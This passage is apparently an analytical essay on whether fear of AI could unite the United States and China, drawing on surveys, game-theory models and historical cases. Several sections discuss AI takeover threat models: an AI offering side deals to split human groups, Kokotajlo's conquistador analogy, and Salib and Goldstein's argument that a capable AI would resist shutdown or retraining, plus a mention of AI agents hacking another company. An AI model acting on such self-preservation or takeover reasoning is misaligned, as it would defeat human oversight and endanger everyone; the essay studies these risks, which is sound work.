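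The correlations in the smallest study are also weak evidence. Before running their regressions, Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average answer from all their answers. This corrects for people who give high or low scores to everything, but it also pushes the results towards a negative relationship, because anyone who scores above their own average on one question must score below it on others.

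In VICE's *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism*, Castelo calls robots a "common threat" to all humans. But prejudice fell even in the rating and bonus studies, where nothing suggested that the robots were dangerous, and Jackson and colleagues conclude that a sense of threat isn't necessary to reduce it. The presence of something nonhuman may have been enough. If so, people might feel closer to each other as AI systems become more lifelike, whether or not those systems threaten anyone. However, none of the six studies measured attitudes toward a foreign government, and a person can be happy to have a Chinese son-in-law and still want their own country to develop superintelligence before China does.

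### Automation and resentment

A larger body of evidence suggests the opposite. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz combined 12 studies of 31,581 people in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020). In American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes to immigrants. Further studies, including experiments, linked this worry to support for restricting immigration. Two kinds of perceived threat from immigrants accounted for the link: practical threats, such as losing jobs to them, and threats to values and ways of life.

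In the last experiment, participants decided whom a company should lay off. They dismissed a larger share of the immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was restructuring, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*.

The same resentment seems to affect elections. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to robots from the kind of job that person would probably have held before automation, how easily machines can do such jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. They found that people with more exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after accounting for other known causes of such support,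 including hostility to foreigners and worries about status.

A country's robot adoption might reflect other economic changes that also drive voters to the right. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the research, dealt with this by using the pace of adoption in other countries to predict the pace at home. It also found that people more exposed to robot adoption were less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

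These voters put much of the blame on immigrants, although automation had not caused any of them to lose a job to an immigrant. *Misattributed blame?* (2021) found a similar pattern in the 2016 American National Election Studies, where workers at higher risk of automation were more opposed to free trade agreements and more in favour of limiting immigration. *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (Buzzelli, 2023) found the pattern in six advanced economies and traced it to a loss of status.

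Information alone may not be enough to redirect the blame for job losses toward automation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people evidence that automation was a much greater risk to jobs than immigration or trade, but they did not change their views on immigration or trade.

### Messages about the AI race

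Job losses are a poor stand-in for a catastrophe that would ruin everyone, so experiments about the AI race itself are more relevant. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults. All the participants in one experiment read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

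- A nationalist article quoted a senior security official and said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- A war-risk article quoted Elon Musk and said that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- A common-humanity article gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of America's advantages.

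Only the war-risk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* puts the reduction at 27 per cent but does not explain what the percentage refers to. The common-humanity article contained the same warning but had no measurable effect on either answer. The appeal to shared humanity therefore added nothing to the fear of war and may have distracted readers from it.

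Many participants also saw no conflict between cooperation and more military investment. Americans on average weakly agreed with both, and 29 per cent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. The war-risk article made people more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives. It may have done this by pointing out the trade-off, without changing how anyone felt about China.

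More recent work also suggests that the most widely shared danger moves people less than narrower ones do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and about children were the most likely to mobilise them, while warnings about human extinction came last in every demographic group. A campaign about jobs and children would win more supporters, but for causes that each country can pursue through its own laws.

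#### Fear and foreign rivals

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features at random, which let them isolate each one's effect on people's choices.

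Overall, people preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, and international rules to national ones by about 3. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI, but it came from Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Support for international rules was weakest in the two countries whose governments would have to make a deal. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

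People who saw AI as risky cared more about safety. But the preference for international rules was stronger among people who already thought their country should work with others even if it lost some sovereignty. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs gave less weight to safety than others did. Most officials and executives come from this group.

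Fear of AI can even go together with support for weapons. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Contrary to what they expected, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of these uses. They suggest that some of these people may see military AI as a strategic necessity, which their own side must have because it is dangerous. This correlation does not prove that frightening someone makes them want military AI. In every country, the least popular use was a weapon that kills without human control.

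Americans' attitudes to China do not seem to depend much on what they know about AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that in spring 2025, 72 per cent of Americans rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from a broader sense of competition with China. If so, teaching people about AI's dangers may not reduce the worry.

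Other polls show less concern with winning the AI race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that only 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, even though three times as many people believed China was ahead as believed America was. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters chose stricter rules in April 2026 even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result, but the poll was commissioned by a coalition of creative organisations that campaigns for responsible AI use.

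Americans can hold these views without feeling any closer to Chinese people. Poll respondents chose between safety and the lead in AI, and they could have chosen safety because they feared American companies. The options did not include an agreement that would also bind China.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a more direct test. In it, 42 people from a LessWrong group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough. The sample was too small to distinguish anything but a very large effect from chance, and participants were asked what they expected governments to do rather than what they wanted.

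### What may decide the direction

Some of the evidence that automation divides people comes from Jackson and colleagues themselves. In data from 37 countries, they found that the countries that automated fastest over 42 years also had a greater rise in open prejudice. They suggest that the effect depends on how people picture the machines. Humanoid robots in a factory look like another group, which makes humans seem alike, whereas a self-checkout till looks like an economic change, and people may respond by competing with each other for the remaining jobs.

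Whether people feel like one group probably also depends on whom they blame for the threat. Reagan's aliens would have come from outside the human race, but a dangerous AI would come from a laboratory in a particular country. When OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, a Chinese observer could have seen either a danger to both countries or just American carelessness.

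Blame could cancel out the effect of greater fear. Suppose an accident raises both countries' estimates of the danger from 12 to 15 per cent, but each now resents the other enough to subtract a quarter of the other's payoff from its own. The crossover from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt then rises from 10 to 15.6 per cent. Although both countries are more afraid, they have moved from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

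Scarcity makes resentment more likely. Rising unemployment explained part of the increase in prejudice across the 37 countries. Institutions may also affect whom people blame. Stanig told PsyPost in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* that he and his colleagues suspect the decline of trade unions is one reason economic distress has helped the right. A union lets workers act together and bargain with their employer, so they have less need to look for someone abroad to blame. In the AI race, first place is scarce because only one country can have it. An agreement to share the benefits of AI might therefore improve relations between the two publics more than another warning about the danger would.

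People may also need to believe that acting together would work. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* describes three experiments in which a perceived threat from robots made people prefer a more hierarchical and unequal society. A strict hierarchy makes life more predictable, which may comfort people when the future looks out of control. The effect was weaker when people thought their society could manage robots well.

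Americans are less sure about managing AI jointly with China. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, respondents gave an average chance of 48 per cent that the two countries could cooperate on making AI systems follow human values. That was the highest figure for the five issues, and the lowest was 40 per cent, for preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties. The boys at Robbers Cave had more reason to be confident, because they could see that the tank was full and only had to get the water out.

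## Whether the threat is common to everyone

Reagan's aliens could have offered one country a share of the spoils for its help against the rest. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system might also bargain, and so might the people who direct one. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives some modest examples. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's might offer itself to the owner's competitor in exchange for resources or a little freedom, or design a vaccine for people who let it use their computers.

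### A side deal with the AI

A small game with invented payoffs illustrates the problem. An AI is trying to take control, and two human groups can each resist it or ally with it. If both resist, they hold it off and each gets 5. If only one allies with it, the AI wins, its ally gets 7 and the other group gets 0. If both ally with it, the AI has little need for either, so each gets 1.

| Illustration | B resists | B allies |
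|---|---|---|
| A resists | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| A allies | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

Group A does better by allying with the AI whatever group B does (7 against 5 if B resists, 1 against 0 if B allies), and the same is true for B. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, although both understand the danger and would be much better off resisting together. Because both groups accept the AI's offer, each gets only 1, and the AI never has to give either of them 7 for its help.

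The offer works only if the groups believe it. Once A has helped to defeat B, nothing holds the AI to its promise. Fearon described the same problem for rising states. Suppose a lone ally gets nothing if the AI breaks its promise. If the chance that the AI keeps it is below 71 per cent, a lone ally expects less than 5 and the game becomes a stag hunt. At 50 per cent, a group should resist if it is more than 40 per cent confident that the other will. An AI could get round this distrust by providing some benefits in advance, such as designs for weapons or medicines. The groups could agree to punish anyone who made a deal, and a penalty above 2 would remove the gain from allying alone, but somebody the AI had not won over would have to impose it.

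Even if AI never rebels, a government that leads in AI could offer other countries access in return for support against its rival. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. A country that accepted might still fear losing control of AI, but it would also have an interest in one side staying ahead.

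### Cortés and his allies

In an essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, describes three early sixteenth-century conquests in which small European forces won with the help of local allies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he made his final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

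Francisco Pizarro reached Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war among the Incas. He captured the emperor, allied with some Inca generals and ruled through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, exploited local conflicts to seize ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI takeover might be a war of "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers". The AI advisers would end up as the real rulers, using the people who obeyed them to put down the rest.

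Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. Readers objected that he had neglected disease, citing Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and Charles Mann's *1493*. He answered that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

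Historians largely support him on the alliances. Matthew Restall and Ross Hassig, both historians of the conquest of Mexico, stress how much the Spanish depended on native allies. But those allies were also fighting for their own reasons. The city-state of Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for generations, and under Spanish rule it kept its own government and some privileges. Resisting alongside the Aztecs was probably never worth 5 to the Tlaxcalans. If it was worth only 1, an offer of 7 was attractive if they saw more than a one in seven chance that Cortés would keep his word. A group that does badly under the existing order is easier to win over, whatever it thinks of the newcomer.

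The comparison with AI fails in several places. Kokotajlo denies that he picked only convenient cases, on the grounds that he predicted he would find a third and then found Afonso. But he was looking for another success, so we can't tell from his search how often such expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four survived.

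The Spanish also needed local people to grow food and work the mines, so even defeated peoples were useful to them. An AI would need people at first, to run power stations and chip factories, but perhaps not for long. The Aztecs and their neighbours had no part in shaping the Spanish and no warning of what they would do, whereas people build AI systems, and governments can test them, share the results and learn from Cortés's conquest. This should make governments warier of such an offer than the Tlaxcalans were, although a government that expects to lose to its rival anyway may still take it.

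### Unequal stakes

The build-or-pause model, like that of Roussel and colleagues, assumes that a catastrophe is equally bad for both countries. Suppose instead that a catastrophe is worth −9 to B but only −2 to A, perhaps because A has better defences. At a 20 per cent danger, A gets 0.4 by building alone and 0 if both pause, so it builds. B then builds too, because it gets −1.8 by building and −2.6 by pausing.

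The sceptic and the worried country ended up in the same position, but they disagreed about the facts, so better evidence might have led them to agree. Here both governments already agree on the facts, so a report or accident would not change A's choice unless it changed their exposure. But A, like the sceptic, prefers a mutual pause (0) to a mutual race (−0.4), so it could still accept a treaty with fast enough monitoring.

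The leading country will not always be safer. It may have the best defences, but it may also depend more on systems that an AI could attack. A country that is behind may have less to lose from disruption and more to gain from a gamble, as when the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model races against a leader that has paused.

Most countries are not in the race. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states in control of AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could build a superintelligence. The rest cannot win, but a catastrophe would kill their people too. They have reason to want the two leaders, America and China, to pause, unless they expect large benefits, such as cheaper medicine, from AI that others build. This may be why, in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the preference for international rules came from the five countries other than America and China. A few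 outsiders make something the leaders need, such as chipmaking machines, and can bargain with it. Others may have to choose which leader to depend on.

Interests also diverge within each country. Suppose AI raises a country's yearly income from 100 to 150 while wages fall from 60 to 50. The income of those who own the companies, land and machines rises from 40 to 100. Their gain of 60 is six times the workers' loss of 10, so they could compensate the workers, but in a market they are not obliged to. Some workers are also owners through their pension funds, but usually don't own enough to replace a salary. Salib and Goldstein compare the possible disruption with the movement of American jobs to China in the early 2000s, and warn that AI could make people's skills obsolete within years instead of decades.

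Leaders and citizens may differ even more, since control of a superintelligence would also bring power at home. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would require speed and secrecy, leaving the public no say. Suppose a leader values winning at 3, because it would end all opposition, while the citizens value it at 0.2. If both value catastrophe at −9, the leader would prefer a pause to building alone only when the danger is above 25 per cent, while the citizens would prefer a pause when it is above about 2 per cent. Rival leaders might still agree to pause superintelligence if the danger were great enough, but each could keep using surveillance systems against its own people, and the agreement would not protect citizens from that.

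### Which losses are shared

How far these divisions matter depends on the danger.

| Danger | Who loses | Who might escape or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone | Nobody |
| Engineered disease | People in nearly every country | Countries with vaccines or closed borders; an attacker that had vaccinated its own side |
| Cyber attack | The target, or everyone connected if the program spreads by itself | The government or criminals behind a targeted attack |
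| Lost jobs | Workers whom AI replaces | Owners, customers and workers whose skills AI makes more valuable |

Extinction is the only one of these losses that nobody can escape. But an AI that intended to kill everyone could promise to spare its allies, and a group that believed the promise would not see the loss as shared. Disease is the next most widely shared threat, because few governments could be sure of keeping an engineered pathogen out. A targeted cyber attack, by contrast, can harm one country and benefit another.

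This makes the common-threat argument harder to use in politics. Warnings about job losses, the harm rivals share least, were among the most effective in the message test described earlier, and warnings about extinction were the least effective. A coalition formed around jobs could break up once one country could compensate its workers or profit at another's expense.

### Does treating AI as an enemy create one?

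Uniting against AI could also provoke the conflict people fear. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model humans and AI as two players that can each ignore or attack the other. Attacking an AI includes switching it off or retraining it to have different goals.

| Salib and Goldstein's game | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

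Humans and capable AIs also face a prisoner's dilemma with each other. The law treats an AI as its owner's property, and a company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. A capable AI would foresee this and resist. Governments would then help the owner, giving the AI a reason to treat all of humanity as its opponent. Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down. On this view, a campaign to unite humanity against AI would only confirm the AI's expectation that people will act against it.

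Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary trades, such as computing power for a medical discovery. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth more to a side than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful surprise attack.

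The game is then a stag hunt, as they acknowledge. With their payoffs, when future trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace if it is more than 17 per cent confident that the other will. If trade is worth only 6,000, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

This objection is weaker against a pause than against hostility toward an AI that already exists. If rivals agree not to build a dangerous system, they have no AI to antagonise. Salib and Goldstein say that forbidding such systems until they are safe might be wise, if it were feasible. They doubt that it is, and ask what to do if development continues.

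Rights could also make an AI strong enough to need neither trade nor peace. Salib and Goldstein think rights would raise the risk only if the AI started out moderately powerful, used its rights to gain power, and became so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war and gain almost nothing from trade. Many people who fear superintelligence expect something close to this. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves, and would forbid them to invest in weapons or political influence.

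Even if peace held, its terms could get worse for humans. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest, so each should accept any peace that leaves it more than 40 per cent. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, it would want at least 72 per cent, and humans would do better to accept anything above 8 per cent than to fight.

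Other writers disagree about how far rights should go. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that shutting down a dangerous AI would be at least as safe and feasible if AIs had rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI ownership of its own weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) and of the computing power it needs to exist. It answers the worry that a superintelligence would not stay loyal partly by arguing that AIs would want the law to protect them from each other. This assumes that the AIs would be rivals, but Salib and Goldstein think that copies of one system with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker.

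Salib and Goldstein also treat humanity as a single player, so their model cannot show how trade with AIs would affect rival countries. The contracts that give an AI a reason to keep the peace with humans in general could also let it favour some humans over others. One country might forbid its AIs to improve themselves while another allowed it to attract the most capable systems. The stricter country would then face pressure to relax its rules. To prevent this, the two countries would need to agree on what each could offer an AI and trust each other to comply.

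## What rivals did under earlier common threats

How rival governments responded to earlier common dangers is more direct evidence than any experiment of how the United States and China might respond to AI. Four questions connect each case to the models: whether the danger would have harmed both sides, whether their own conduct could change it, what a country could gain by defecting while others cooperated, and whether the others would have noticed.

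### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to place atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea back to 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race after the war. Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations commission on the subject. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal then worked out a detailed plan with Robert Oppenheimer's help, and the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a modified version.

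Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed the most dangerous facilities, starting with uranium mines, and inspected countries for secret work. No government could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied within days with the Gromyko Plan, under which countries would ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls later. The talks had failed by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

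Either order would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own project while America still had bombs, and Gromyko's required America to disarm on a promise it could not check. Cheating also offered an enormous advantage, because a few hidden bombs would give a country far more power if no other country had any.

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union did not yet share the nuclear danger in the sense the argument requires. Everyone could imagine a nuclear war that ruined both countries, but only the United States could drop a bomb on the other. For Stalin, the pressing danger was the American monopoly, and a Soviet bomb would end it. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a scholar's summary of a 2026 paper on the bomb, President Truman was only half persuaded that international control was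 necessary, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the threat, governments had built their defences around the weapons and would have found them hard to give up.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". The two powers expected different things from the talks, their interests clashed around the world, and distrust had been growing since early 1945. At least one of them probably did not fully believe in the common danger, so the episode cannot show that rivals will fail to agree when both fully believe in one.

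The United States and the Soviet Union did reach two agreements in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

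By 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, so an accidental war threatened both. They were also asking much less of each other than in 1946. Neither could gain by refusing a hotline, because each wanted the other to be able to reach it in an emergency. The test ban restricted weapons research, but cheating was difficult because open-air tests release radioactive debris that other countries can detect. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban.

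The crisis was probably not the only cause. The three governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 and had stopped testing for almost three years before the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Public anger about radioactive fallout, which harmed people in every country, was also growing.

The arms race continued even though the two superpowers had dealt with the fallout from testing and reduced the risk of a misunderstanding. Both carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, and the Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

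### Biological weapons and smallpox

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The convention has no inspection system. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

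The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted to the programme only in 1992. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, describes it as the largest biological weapons programme ever, and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons.

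Biological weapons were only partly a common threat, because anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person and a government can vaccinate its own troops against some diseases that do. The United States and the Soviet Union also had different reasons for signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that renouncing them might discourage poorer countries from acquiring them. America therefore had little to gain by cheating. Soviet planners thought the weapons were worth having, and they could hide the work in laboratories that also made vaccines.

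Distrust may also have contributed. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in 1991. Inspections might have removed that excuse much earlier, but the Soviet Union might have refused to sign a treaty that required them.

The same two governments worked together against smallpox during these years. A Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958. The World Health Organization stepped up the effort in 1967 under an American, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and experts. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

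Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have gained by holding back from the campaign against smallpox. The United States had been free of the disease for years, but as long as it survived anywhere, the country had to keep vaccinating its people and checking travellers, which cost about $150 million a year. The entire international campaign cost about $300 million, so the United States alone could have paid for it with two years' savings. A Soviet gift of vaccine to India did not strengthen the United States against the Soviet Union. Each country that eliminated smallpox also made it easier for its neighbours to do so.

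But eradication requires success in every country, and one country that cannot control the disease can undo the work of the rest. Barrett's slides for a talk, *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, list smallpox and polio together with "weakest links and failed states". Polio has survived partly because vaccinators cannot safely reach every child in areas of conflict.

Success against smallpox made the virus more useful as a weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating and their people gradually lost their immunity. Alibek said that the Soviet programme produced the virus in large quantities in the 1980s. A government can thus cooperate sincerely against a disease and later exploit the weakness that results.

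### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited them. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the protocol and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

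Scott Barrett, the economist who ran some of the threshold experiments described earlier, attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to how it changed each country's payoffs. In *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, he distinguishes agreements that urge states to act for the common good from those that punish free riders and those that coordinate what states do. According to Gorecki's (2019) account of Barrett's work, the protocol coordinates states by barring members from trading CFCs with non-members.

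Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reproduce a simple version of his model. Suppose there are *N* identical countries. Joining costs a country *c* and brings every country, itself included, a benefit *b*. Members and non-members do not trade the restricted goods with each other, and losing one trading partner costs *g*. If *z* other countries have joined, another gains by joining when

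*z* > (*N* − 1)/2 + (*c* − *b*)/(2*g*)

Suppose there are 101 countries, with *c* = 10, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.3. If all join, each receives 101 in benefits at a cost of 10. The table shows what one country gains or loses by joining without the trade ban, with the ban, and with both the ban and a cheap substitute that lowers *c* to 4.

| Other countries that have joined | No trade ban | Trade ban | Trade ban and substitute |
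|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −39 | −33 |
| 50 | −9 | −9 | −3 |
| 65 | −9 | 0 | 6 |
| 100 | −9 | 21 | 27 |

Without the ban, this is a prisoner's dilemma with 101 players. The ban turns it into a stag hunt, in which a country wants to join if more than 65 others have. The substitute lowers that number to 55. The first few members would suffer because they would lose trade with nearly everyone. The real treaty avoided this problem by taking effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption.

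The ban also prevents "leakage", in which factories move to countries outside the treaty and carry on selling to those inside. It would have worked less well if CFCs had been expensive to replace. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* stresses that people could easily grasp the danger of skin cancer, that scientists agreed on its cause, and that reasonable substitutes were available. Most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs, and some influential ones expected this even if they acted alone. In the model, such a country would have *c* below *b* and would cut its emissions without any treaty, so the powerful countries had little temptation to keep emitting.

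Others give more credit to how the treaty treated its members. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance*, attribute its success to equity, flexibility and accountability. Developing countries had more time and later received money to help them comply. A clause also let the Soviet Union finish factories already in its five-year plan. These explanations are compatible with Barrett's, because concessions also make joining easier, but if they are right, a trade threat alone might have made countries resentful instead of persuading them to join.

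Outsiders could also catch some violations by measuring gases in the air, which violators could not hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

### Climate change and Covid-19

The Montreal Protocol has done more to limit greenhouse gases than the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, according to *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009). This was a side effect, since CFCs also trap heat. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew without penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own pledges and face no penalty for breaking them. Keohane (2016) found that the UN process had produced much "climate talk" and little "climate action", and *Pessimism and Optimism in the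 Debate on Climate Change* notes that global emissions have risen despite the conferences.

A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and receives only a small share of the benefit, much of it decades later. The whole economy also depends on fossil fuels. Secrecy is a lesser obstacle, because countries can see roughly how much coal, oil and gas the others burn. Barrett told Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute". The Paris Agreement does not provide it. Countries also don't know exactly where the dangerous thresholds lie. Hurlstone and colleagues estimate from experiments that scientists might have to narrow the uncertainty to between 10 and 30 per cent of the threshold's value before fear of crossing it would get countries to cooperate.

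Trade penalties are harder to use here. If joining the treaty in the example above cost 40 instead of 10 and trade losses stayed the same, even the last country left outside would not join. To bring the tipping point back to 65, the loss per trading partner would have to rise from 0.3 to 1.3, for members as well as outsiders. This is one reason Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or seem legitimate. He recommends separate but linked agreements, some of them on single gases.

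The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate club whose members would give each other trade benefits, which *Earth stewardship* likens to the Montreal Protocol's strategy. But Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) point out in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a public good creates at best a coordination game, in which countries would still have to reach the good equilibrium.

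Covid-19 frightened people and endangered every country within months, and each country's conduct affected the others, yet the United States and China mostly traded accusations. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease, and China later withheld data on its earliest cases. Governments banned exports of masks and medicines.

The result differed from smallpox because Covid vaccines were scarce at first. The smallpox vaccine was old, cheap and plentiful. In early 2021, competition for Covid vaccines was close to zero-sum, because a dose sent abroad was one fewer at home and the countries that vaccinated first could reopen first. Rich countries bought most of the early supply. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half.

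Countries also had a reason to conceal bad news. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments responded with travel bans. There was some cooperation. A Chinese laboratory had published the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine makers around the world used it. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, but without the United States, which had announced it was leaving the organization.

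### Sears's ten threats

Nathan Sears, the political scientist quoted earlier on states and human survival, made the most systematic attempt to compare such cases. He completed his dissertation shortly before his death in 2023. He looked at ten attempts to have a danger treated as a threat to all humanity that justified extraordinary action, and counted four as at least partly successful:

| At least partly successful | Failed |
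|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | International control of atomic energy |
| Biological weapons | Prohibition of nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear winter | Global warming |
| The ozone hole | The climate emergency |
| | Loss of biodiversity |
| | Artificial intelligence |

Sears studied three of these attempts in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. His dissertation abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, attributes the outcomes to agreement or rivalry among the great powers. The danger can be described as a threat to humanity or as a threat from a rival nation, and which description prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence, and what leaders believe. He concluded that attempts fail when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common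 danger.

This fits 1946 well, but the ten cases are not independent tests, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among the successes, because the Soviet Union went on to violate it, and suggests that Sears could have added the superpowers' limits on anti-missile defences. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, say that no attempt concerning nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, although Sears counts two of the nuclear attempts as successes. They blame policymakers' tendency to treat such threats as permanent.

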